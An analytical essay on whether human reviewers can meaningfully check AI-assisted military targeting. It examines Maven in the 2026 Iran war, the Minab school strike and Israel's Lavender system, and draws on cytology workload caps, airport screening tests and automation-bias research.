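The main American program for this work is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, AI first analyzes images and flags objects of interest, then analysts review and validate the labels. CSIS cites a 2022 estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day's images from one company's satellites. So people could never have examined everything, but analysts who use Maven mostly examine what the software has flagged. Maven also helps with later steps.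 *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon used it in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

The steps after approval can be even faster. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports, based on conversations with the company, that parts of its platform can be automated until a person only has to approve a target, after which the system links the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet. With such a system, a lawyer or analyst with doubts would have to raise them before the approval, because no human step would follow it.

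### The 20-second claim about Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had relied heavily on Lavender to list suspected militants in Gaza. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The 20-second figure appears to be one officer's first-hand account of their own habit, not a measurement of how long officers generally took.

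In its official reply, the Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender existed but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". It called the figures in the report "baseless in fact". The parts of the reply that The Cove quotes don't include the military's own figure for review time, so readers have only an anonymous estimate and the military's denial to go on.

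Later reporting gave more weight to the rules that commanders had set. Kahn and colleagues, citing work by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, conclude that the account of officers deciding within seconds was "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They infer this from journalism, in a footnote, and give no data on approval times. The two accounts may be compatible, since an officer might spend 20 seconds on a name because the rules required nothing more.

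Writers have nevertheless come to treat the claim as more certain as they repeat it. The Cove describes the figure as disputed, then a few paragraphs later treats the reported 20 seconds as evidence of "a cognitive failure". In the *Black Box Warfare* experiments, Israeli personnel were more reluctant to approve strikes when software proposed them, which is some evidence that people don't simply defer to the machine, though the participants apparently had no deadline.

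Three choices affect who dies in such a campaign: how sure the army must be that a person is a militant, how many civilian deaths it will accept, and how long an officer spends checking. Suppose a strict confidence threshold produces a list of 1,000 people, 90% of them militants, and a looser one produces a list of 3,000, 75% of them militants. The looser threshold raises the number of wrongly listed people from 100 to 750 before any officer has looked at a name. Longer reviews might remove some of them, but the commander who loosened the threshold created the additional errors.

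Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant. The Israeli military disputed the report's account of its directives. If the sources were right, an officer could spend 20 minutes on a case, correctly identify the militant without deferring to a machine, and still approve a strike expected to kill 15 neighbours. More review time would help a man whom Lavender had wrongly listed, but it would not protect the neighbours of a man it had listed correctly unless the rules changed too.

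### What is documented about Maven in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites Reuters for the claim that the Maven software supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. "Supported" could mean the software proposed a target, or only that staff used it to display a map.

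A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer, because many people work in parallel and staff could have approved the first day's targets well in advance. The pace of strikes shows how many targets people had to review, but not when or how carefully they reviewed them.

The claims about time saved come partly from named officials. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command (the headquarters for the Middle East), said AI could help planners do hours or days of work in seconds, according to Defense One (2026). Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes Maven as reducing hours or days of planning to minutes. Neither account breaks the saving down by task. Reviewers may have had longer to think if the software saved time on searching for images and copying coordinates, but they had less time if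 it shortened vetting.

The best-known staffing figure predates the war. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with 20 people, performed comparably to a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000. They also say Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Since 2,000 divided by 20 is also 100, that second figure may actually describe the reduction in staff. They don't give an error rate for either group, so the comparison is better evidence of output than of careful review.

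By a rough calculation with the capacity formula, 20 people on eight-hour shifts would have 9.6 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, before subtracting breaks, and 2,000 people would have 16 hours. Central Command surely had more than 20 people at work, and it had longer than a day to prepare. But an organization that uses all the staff time it saves to cut staff or add targets has none of that time left for checking.

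Pressure to find targets can also grow as a war continues. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, an unnamed former senior military official says that after about two weeks of any conflict, a force is working through its prepared list and commanders start demanding more targets. Axios's unnamed sources said that by July, Cooper had told the Pentagon and the White House that the target list in Iran was mostly exhausted. A reviewer at that stage might have more time for each proposed target, but the evidence for each would probably be weaker.

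Evidence on the software's accuracy is thin and dated. According to Pentagon figures published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time overall and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather, compared with an overall 84% for human analysts. The software may have improved considerably since. Anthropic's model Claude was also part of Maven, and many commentators assumed that it was choosing the targets. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) calls this mistaken and treats Maven as the more important system. An unnamed Anthropic official told Washington Technology that the company had not validated Claude for compiling target lists, which is concerning whatever Claude's role was.

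### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157. Other counts go as high as 182, the figure Iranian state media reported.

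The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which was a lawful target. The school building had once been part of the base but had been separate for about a decade, and by 2018 commercial satellite images showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would lead an investigation, WFMD reported. Cooper told lawmakers on May 19 that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Central Command had received the investigator's findings in April, according to CNN reporting carried by KEYT. An official attributed the delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until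 after the November 3 elections. The Pentagon had not released it by November 26.

Accounts of the investigators' findings have come mostly from CNN in July and Bloomberg in September. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) summarizes the CNN report, and *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes the Bloomberg report. Twenty-five senators also listed several reported failures in a July letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026).

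| Reported finding | Where it appeared | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Central Command officers created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data | The New York Times | Unnamed people briefed on the preliminary findings |
| In 2019 an analyst noted that the site seemed to have become a school, but in a tool with no link to the targeting database | Senators' letter; Bloomberg | Unnamed officials; the senators cite press reports |
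| Staff reviewed the site several more times without updating the database | Senators' letter | Press reports |
| Officials bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for "expediency" | CNN | Three unnamed sources |
| No civilian-harm official reviewed the site; Central Command's team for this had shrunk from ten people to one | Bloomberg | Unnamed officials |
| Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence | Bloomberg | Unnamed officials |
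| The school was "clearly identifiable", and the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence" | UN fact-finding mission | Official record, which the US State Department rejects as not credible |

Several of these reports describe the same unreleased investigation, so they don't independently confirm one another. They agree that the data was outdated, which makes that the best-supported finding about the cause.

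### Whether AI, old data or people were responsible

The mistake began with a database entry that was already wrong years before the war, and staff using paper maps could have made the same mistake from that entry. No public evidence shows that image-recognition software mistook the school for a military building, or that Claude proposed it as a target. Semafor's unnamed sources blamed people rather than AI. Reviewers who saw only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the building was military, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new satellite images.

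AI may still have contributed less directly. If staff skipped a check because they expected Maven to warn them, they made an omission error. The evidence for this is Bloomberg's account that some staff expected such warnings, but it does not establish that the people who approved the Minab coordinates were among them.

CNN's sources gave a different account. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts about old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them. Two sources said that senior commanders did not want to delay the target lists significantly, according to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026). Ignoring a warning is a different failure from trusting software that gives none. Both accounts could be true if one program warned that the entry was old and staff assumed that another would catch any error that mattered,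 or if the accounts describe different people. Only the full report or the software's records could settle this.

Haste played a part if either account is right, but the school building could not move. The senators point out that the administration spent weeks planning the war. Bloomberg's sources said that an order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February and left staff much less time to finalize targets than in past conflicts. They said Maven helped staff do in minutes work that once took hours. In the terms Amoroso and colleagues use, the time pressure therefore came from superiors, not from the target. Commanders could have struck the base that day and held off on this building until someone had looked at a recent image.

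Whether Maven made that shortage worse depends on what Central Command would have done without the software. Central Command might have attacked fewer targets, in which case Maven's speed helped put the school on the list. Or it might have attacked just as many with even less checking. Defense One infers that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate each step. That is plausible, but the strike alone cannot prove it, because the analyst's note had already gone unused for more than six years when the rush began.

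Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". According to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), the company added a feature to Maven after the strike that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and by November it was emphasizing civilian protection. The new feature shows that software could perform such a check, but it does not prove that the earlier version was at fault, because companies often add safeguards after accidents that their products did not cause. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts think more automation could have helped, for example by routinely comparing target lists with Google Maps.

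On present evidence, the best-supported cause is people's failure to correct and verify old data. Overreliance on software probably contributed, but this is less certain. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blamed AI overstates the findings, which also include old intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. "Human error" is also too narrow if it suggests one careless officer, because by these accounts the failures involved analysts, database managers, commanders and the officials who cut the civilian-harm teams. An approving officer who saw only the faulty entry could have made the same decision even with an hour to study it.

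### The September hearing and the Pentagon's answers

On September 16, 2026, the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Massachusetts Boston and a governance institute, and none from the Pentagon.

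The witnesses testified publicly and by name, which makes their claims easier to challenge than an anonymous quotation. But none of them represented a unit that was choosing targets in Iran, so their statements about review there are mostly informed inference. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, one of the five witnesses, told O'Connor in November that operators' time for reviewing intelligence is "exceedingly small", but he did not give a number.

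The Pentagon's policy is that people select all targets, according to Defense One. Cooper said in March that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". In an interview carried by MyJoyOnline, the head of Palantir's British business said that a human always makes the ultimate decision, adding that this is "the current set-up". In September, a Pentagon spokesperson said the Minab incident was still under investigation and declined to comment further.

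These answers show, at most, that a person was present. The witnesses were asking whether that person could judge, which a policy on who selects targets does not show. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress had already asked Hegseth about AI's role in choosing targets. In their letter, the senators asked for the complete investigation, an unclassified version and a plan to prevent a recurrence, all by July 20. The investigation was still unpublished four months after that date.

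### Records that would settle the question

Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, propose that lawmakers question defence officials about AI targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Three kinds of record would answer most of what the wartime reporting leaves open:

- **Review times.** For each target, the military would need to show when the recommendation appeared, when each person opened the file and when the commander approved it. A total of four hours means little if the file sat unread for all but 20 seconds. Times from the weeks before February 28 matter as much as those from the first day.
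- **Rejection rates.** These should cover each step separately, with reasons. If analysts had already removed the bad targets, a commander who approved 99% of the rest might be doing the job well. Investigators would also need to recheck a sample of approved targets.
- **The information shown to approvers.** For Minab, this means the date of the satellite image on the screen, the database entry, any warning about its age, and whether the approver could see the analyst's note. For Gaza, it means the evidence beside each name, together with the confidence threshold and the limit on civilian deaths in force that day.

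Some of this data probably exists, because CNN's sources described alerts inside the targeting platform, and software that can show an alert can usually record who dismissed it. Armed forces have legitimate reasons to keep individual files secret, but they could publish median times and rejection rates without naming a target or revealing a source.

Records of what strikes hit would help too. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks a decision afterwards, whether a person or a machine made it. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing practice can make the same error faster.

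Even good casualty figures can be hard to interpret. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines early American use of military AI in Somalia and finds that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that the software reduced it. But the Pentagon launched Maven in 2017, the same year President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. As with Lavender, a researcher would need to know the rules in force for each strike to separate the software's effect from the effect of the risks commanders had agreed to accept.

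## Measures meant to keep human review effective

Better records would show whether wartime reviewers had time to judge, but would not give them more time. Employers and regulators have tried to protect human review by limiting caseloads, testing reviewers' attention, redesigning their displays, and training or adding staff. Most of the evidence comes from outside the armed forces, and the best-documented limit on caseloads is in cervical cancer screening in the United States.

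### A legal limit on slides per day

In a Pap test, a cytotechnologist looks for abnormal cells among the thousands on a microscope slide. Most slides are normal, so a screener who hurries may not learn of a mistake for years. In November 1987 The Wall Street Journal described "Pap mills" that gave screeners an incentive to rush. In *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010), the pathologist Ann Moriarty recalled laboratories paying by the case or setting quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Witnesses told Congress in 1988 that overworked and unqualified staff were making errors that could kill (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1988).

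The resulting law, the *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988*, required the Secretary of Health and Human Services to limit how many slides one person may screen in 24 hours. Congress left the number to the department, which chose 100 in 1992. The rule is now 42 CFR 493.1274, though some documents still cite its old number, 493.1257. A screener must spend at least eight hours on 100 slides, an average of at least 4.8 minutes each, and someone who screens for only four hours may examine at most 50.

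Laboratories must record each person's slides and hours, set a personal limit based on performance, and reassess that limit every six months. Under the regulation, as quoted by ASCT (2012), a cytotechnologists' society, the maximum "must not be employed as an individual's performance target". Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector, told Paxton that in practice 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists had their personal limits set at the legal maximum. He had never seen a laboratory discover on its own that a screener had exceeded the limit. When inspectors found a violation, the laboratory had to rescreen everything that person had examined that day.

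Nobody appears to have measured the workload cap's effect on missed cancers, partly because Congress introduced proficiency tests and rescreening in the same law. Moriarty considered workload limits one of the main reasons quality had improved, but said the original number had no scientific backing. *Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* used a simulation to estimate that if laboratories missed 5% of abnormalities instead of 15%, there would be 66 fewer invasive cancers per 100,000 women at average risk. The estimate covers greater accuracy from any cause and assumes that higher prices would not keep women from being screened.

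### What screeners gave up when they hurried

The evidence is better on what happens as the daily number of slides rises. *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) followed three screeners in Indianapolis for eight weeks. A machine picked out 22 areas of each slide for the screener to examine. If any looked abnormal, the screener had to check the whole slide. The screeners worked at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe, and finally towards a target about 15% higher. Colleagues rescreened every slide.

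| Measure | Usual speed | Fastest phase |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides checked in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.6% |
| Abnormal slides missed | 11 of 2,795 slides | 21 of 3,107 slides |

The paper gives 8.3% for abnormal slides in the fastest phase, but its counts for the three screeners combine to 8.6%. A fall from 10.4% to 8.6% would happen by chance only about one time in 60, whereas the rise in missed cases was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The study had three screeners and a fixed order of phases, so fatigue could also explain some of the decline.

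Interviews afterwards help explain the numbers. Under pressure, the screeners stopped looking beyond the areas the machine had selected, and they ignored subtle signs that would normally have led them to check the whole slide. They also stopped showing difficult cases to colleagues because it took too long. Managers had told them the target was not a quota, but the screeners treated it as one. An officer with a long list of proposed targets might save time similarly, by looking only at what the software has highlighted and not calling anyone.

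### Counting a slide that AI has already searched

Machine assistance made the cap harder to apply. When the FDA approved the first such system in 2003, it allowed up to 200 slides a day. In 2010 it clarified that a slide counts as half if the screener examines only the areas the machine selected, and as one and a half if the screener then checks the whole slide. Professional bodies still thought the limit was too high. The American Society of Cytopathology (2012) recommended that laboratories average no more than 70 slides a day, counted this way, and that screeners work at most seven hours of an eight-hour shift at screening. ASCP (2012), a society for pathologists and laboratory staff, warned of a potential safety risk to women.

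The FDA kept the same formula for a newer system in which AI searches a digital scan and displays a gallery of suspicious cells. Under the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, a screener may review up to 200 digital cases a day, or one every 2.4 minutes. In the manufacturer's trial, the median review times of 12 cytologists ranged from 46 to 148 seconds, and the faster ones were not clearly less accurate. Reviewers detected 81.5% of high-grade abnormalities and cancers with the AI and 74.0% with a microscope alone, but they also raised more false alarms with the AI.

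The trial only weakly supports doubling the number of cases. It compared people who each worked at their own pace, and the faster readers may have been more skilled. About 36% of the reviews involved abnormal slides, compared with about 10% in the Indianapolis laboratory, so the cytologists had much more to keep them alert. An experiment that hurried the same people through mostly normal slides would be more informative.

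The formula counts independent checking as work. Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024) tells reviewers to look at the entire gallery and return to the glass slide if they are uncertain. Returning to the slide counts as much toward the daily limit as two more digital cases, so a laboratory can't expect a careful reviewer to complete as many cases. But if a manager treats 200 as a quota, every extra check makes it harder to reach.

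Workload limits are under pressure to rise. In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* proposed raising the state's stricter cap on gynecologic slides from 80 to 100. The IBMS, Britain's professional body for biomedical scientists, cites modelling in which AI cuts review and reporting time from 12.9 to 4.0 minutes a slide. A health service could spend some of the time saved on difficult slides, or it could give each person about three times as many slides.

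A military headquarters could adopt a similar cap, record reviewers' hours, and count recommendations that need outside checks more heavily toward the cap. Commanders would then have to add reviewers or accept fewer recommendations. The cap would not help against an incoming attack, because the enemy decides how many missiles arrive.

### Planting known errors among the real cases

A cap gives reviewers time but doesn't ensure that they use it to look carefully. Airports address this with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener reports the threat, then reveals that it was a test.

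Planted threats are meant to counter screeners' tendency to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in artificial images of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Planted threats make threats seem more common, and they also measure the share of known threats that each screener catches.

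But screeners can learn to recognize planted images, because the image library is finite and a badly inserted weapon may overlap other objects in a way that no real one could. They might then score well on planted images and still miss real threats. Planted images also test only one step of the process. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover federal testers got mock weapons and explosives past US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, though the airports were already using planted images. Some of those failures involved body searches, so they don't show that the X-ray screeners were inattentive.

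A targeting headquarters that handles 960 recommendations a day could plant ten wrong ones among them to measure how often its officers catch errors. This would take about 1% of its review time. After ten days it would have 100 results. If officers had caught 60, their true catch rate would probably lie between 50% and 70%. Getting a reliable figure for each officer would take months. Planting wrong recommendations could also be dangerous, since test data in a live system caused the false nuclear alarm of 1979. If an officer approved a planted recommendation, the software would have to withdraw it before it could reach a unit that fires.

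Proficiency tests also need to run at the speed of the work. Congress wanted cytology tests to take place under "normal working conditions", but the department allowed two hours for ten slides. That is five slides an hour, while the workload cap permits 12.5. Two consumer groups sued. CMS's *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program* (2009) recounts that the department proposed a faster test after losing in court, then won an appeal and kept the slower one. Critics of the faster test had argued that the test contained unusually many abnormal slides and caused more stress than normal work. That is a fair reason to allow extra time, but passing the slower test doesn't show that someone can recognize abnormal cells at working speed.

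### Judging first, and giving reasons either way

Another approach is to hide the machine's advice until the reviewer has recorded an answer, so that the reviewer has an opinion to compare with it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which 199 people chose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier with help from a simulated AI. People relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they immediately saw the advice and an explanation. Participants gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings.

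A similar design slowed down the fighter pilots in Munich, and some of them got around it by deliberately entering poor settings. An employer who wants software to save time will not be keen on a method that makes the reviewer do the whole task first. Using the method on a random tenth of cases would take less time and would show how often reviewers reach the machine's answer on their own.

Another measure is to require reviewers to give reasons when they accept the machine's answer as well as when they reject it. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that when staff have to justify only their disagreements, the machine's answer becomes the standard against which they must defend their own. If a short written reason takes 15 seconds, it uses about 6% of a four-minute review but more than 60% of a 24-second one. Reviewers in a hurry would also paste the same sentence into every case, so the form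 should ask for a fact from the case, such as the date of the newest image.

What reviewers are accountable for also matters. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made fewer errors of commission and omission when they were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy. Accountability for a separate tracking task did not help. An army that judges its officers by the number of targets they process should therefore not expect that accountability to make them more accurate.

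Jovchevski and colleagues also propose "reflection machines", programs that question the reviewer instead of recommending an answer. One might ask what else could explain the evidence or point out that a patient is unusual, then follow up on the reply. A related tool, the "defeater", displays a reason to doubt the recommendation, such as a warning that the data is unreliable or evidence for a different conclusion. At Minab, the warning could have given the age of the database entry, and the evidence could have included the painted walls and football pitch.

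Little evidence yet shows that these tools work under pressure. Their proponents accept that they are unsuitable for decisions that take seconds, that too many warnings could overload people, and that answering the questions could become another routine. According to CNN, officials preparing for the Iran war bypassed warnings about old intelligence. A defeater would have more effect if the system blocked approval until someone supplied a newer image, but attacks that can't wait would need an exception.

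### Explanations that make checking easier

Explaining an AI's suggestions to reviewers is one possible remedy, but it can also make a wrong suggestion more convincing. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which explanations did not consistently stop people from accepting incorrect suggestions and sometimes made them more likely to accept them. Something similar happened to the dermatology physicians who abandoned right answers because a cited source seemed to support the AI. *Black Box Warfare*, however, reports that explanations led Israeli personnel to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully.

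The difference may depend partly on whether the explanation makes the answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). When a maze was hard to solve and the AI highlighted its proposed route, people could check whether the route ran through a wall. They accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. The damage map in the pilots' cockpit worked similarly.

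By this standard, a confidence score of 94% is a poor explanation because an officer can't check it against anything. A dated photograph with the suspected weapon circled is better, though the officer would still need to know what the program left out. Explanations also take time to read, so a hurried officer may do better with a clear picture than with a long explanation.

### Training and a second reviewer

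Training seems to work better when people experience the machine's failures instead of just hearing about them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey compared the two methods in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), using a simulated life-support system. Trainees who had encountered wrong diagnoses checked the aid's later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The Army gave its Patriot crews neither kind of training on the system's known errors. Amoroso and colleagues similarly want training to develop "reflective skepticism" rather than familiarity with procedures. Because training happens mostly before the operation, it is one of the few measures that take no time from a hurried decision.

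In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues had people monitor a simulated flight alone or in pairs. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors (following wrong automated advice) but not omission errors (missing problems the automation didn't flag). Pairs made both kinds of error about as often as people working alone.

The result for pairs is discouraging for rules that add a second reviewer, because each person may relax knowing that the other is checking. Even a reviewer who works separately can miss a lot. Elsheikh and colleagues cite an estimate that rescreening finds only about 30% of the abnormal slides that the first screener missed. New York requires laboratories to re-examine 10% of the gynecologic slides that a cytotechnologist has called negative. If those slides were a random sample and rescreening caught 30% of the misses among them, it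 would find about 3% of all misses. Rescreening can still reveal a careless screener, but it won't catch most missed abnormal slides.

A second reviewer is more useful if they examine different evidence and don't know the first reviewer's answer. One officer might examine the drone footage while another calls units near the building. If they work at the same time, the decision takes little longer, though it uses twice as many people. The Cove article suggests requiring a second authority only for strikes above a set level of risk and fixing the maximum delay in advance. It also proposes five questions for the legal officer, starting with whether the evidence is sufficient without the AI. In the article's 90-second scenario, the legal officer would have six seconds for each question and its answer. These procedures are untested, and the questions would probably work better during planning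 than in the final 90 seconds.

### Approving a ship's defence in advance

When there is no time for human review, people can make the important choices beforehand. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed limits on how long, where and on what scale autonomous weapons operate, along with human supervision and a way to switch them off. Amoroso and colleagues treat such limits as a starting point for keeping human control meaningful.

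Suppose the ship's radar detects eight missiles skimming the sea 28 kilometres away at 300 metres a second. They will arrive in about 93 seconds. If the crew has to fire before the missiles come within 12 kilometres, it has 53 seconds, or less than seven seconds per missile. The captain knew hours earlier that an attack was possible and could have approved automatic fire under the following conditions.

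| Condition | Setting | Error it guards against | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Below 100 metres, faster than 250 metres a second, and on course to pass within two kilometres | Shooting down an airliner at normal height | No automatic fire at a missile diving from high altitude |
| Area | A 60-degree sector facing the enemy coast, out to 25 kilometres | Hitting friendly aircraft that return from another direction | Attacks from elsewhere need manual approval |
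| Time | 30 minutes unless the captain renews it | Relying on an old picture of the airspace | Repeated interruptions |
| Stop conditions | Manual control if identification equipment fails or a friendly aircraft enters the sector | Firing when the system can't tell friend from enemy | Loss of automatic defence, perhaps during an attack |

Past accidents suggest why each detail matters. Iran Air 655 was far too high to meet the first condition. A friendly fighter flying low and fast towards the ship would meet it, so the crew would depend on the sector and the stop conditions. The watch on the USS Gettysburg did not know that its identification system was failing, so the equipment has to test itself and report any fault. The Patriot crew in 2003 relied on a description of enemy missiles that had also been set in advance, but it was so broad that a returning Tornado fitted it.

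The captain could test the conditions by running recordings of ordinary air traffic through the system. If none of 3,000 harmless contacts triggered a decision to fire, the true rate of such errors would probably be below one in 1,000. The result would be reassuring only if the recordings resembled the airspace on the day of the attack.

### Control, or delegation under another name

Those who see this as real control can point out that the captain's decision meets the four conditions much better than a seven-second review. The captain has hours to think, intelligence from sources other than the ship's radar, experienced advisers and the freedom to say no. Approving each shot by hand would add hardly any judgment. The captain also remains answerable for the settings, which investigators can read afterwards.

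The opposing view is that the captain has approved a description rather than a specific target, so nobody judges whether the object now approaching is a missile. A badly chosen condition will produce the same mistake whenever the same circumstances arise, while a tired officer might make it only once. Renewals could also become a formality, since a 30-minute limit requires 48 of them a day. Such a defence may also be exempt from senior review under Directive 3000.09, in which case there might be no further careful decision after the captain's.

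Whether this counts as control depends mainly on how well the captain can predict what the system will attack. Speed, height and course distinguish a sea-skimming missile from nearly everything else, so a captain who has tested the settings can predict the system's targets fairly well. No similar measurements distinguish a militant from a civilian, or a barracks from a school. If a commander approved strikes in advance on "buildings the enemy is using", the software would decide which buildings those are. Advance approval is therefore a reasonable substitute for review in missile defence, but a poor one in most strikes on people and buildings, where the attacker can usually wait for a review.

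### A checklist for legislators and commanders

1. Which checks could change the answer, and how long do several ordinary crews need to complete them at working pace?
2. What is the most cases one reviewer may handle in an hour, and who outside the unit inspects the records?
3. Can the reviewer see evidence that the program did not select or summarize?
4. Does refusing take any more effort, or carry any more career risk, than approving?
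5. What share of known errors do reviewers catch, and when did someone last measure it?
6. If there are two reviewers, does each decide without seeing the other's answer?
7. If time runs out, does the system hold fire or act, and who chose that default?
8. If a commander approves a class of targets in advance, what are the limits on type, area and time, what stops the system, and how did it perform on recorded harmless traffic?
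9. Which named person must reduce the pace or suspend the system when any of these answers is unsatisfactory?
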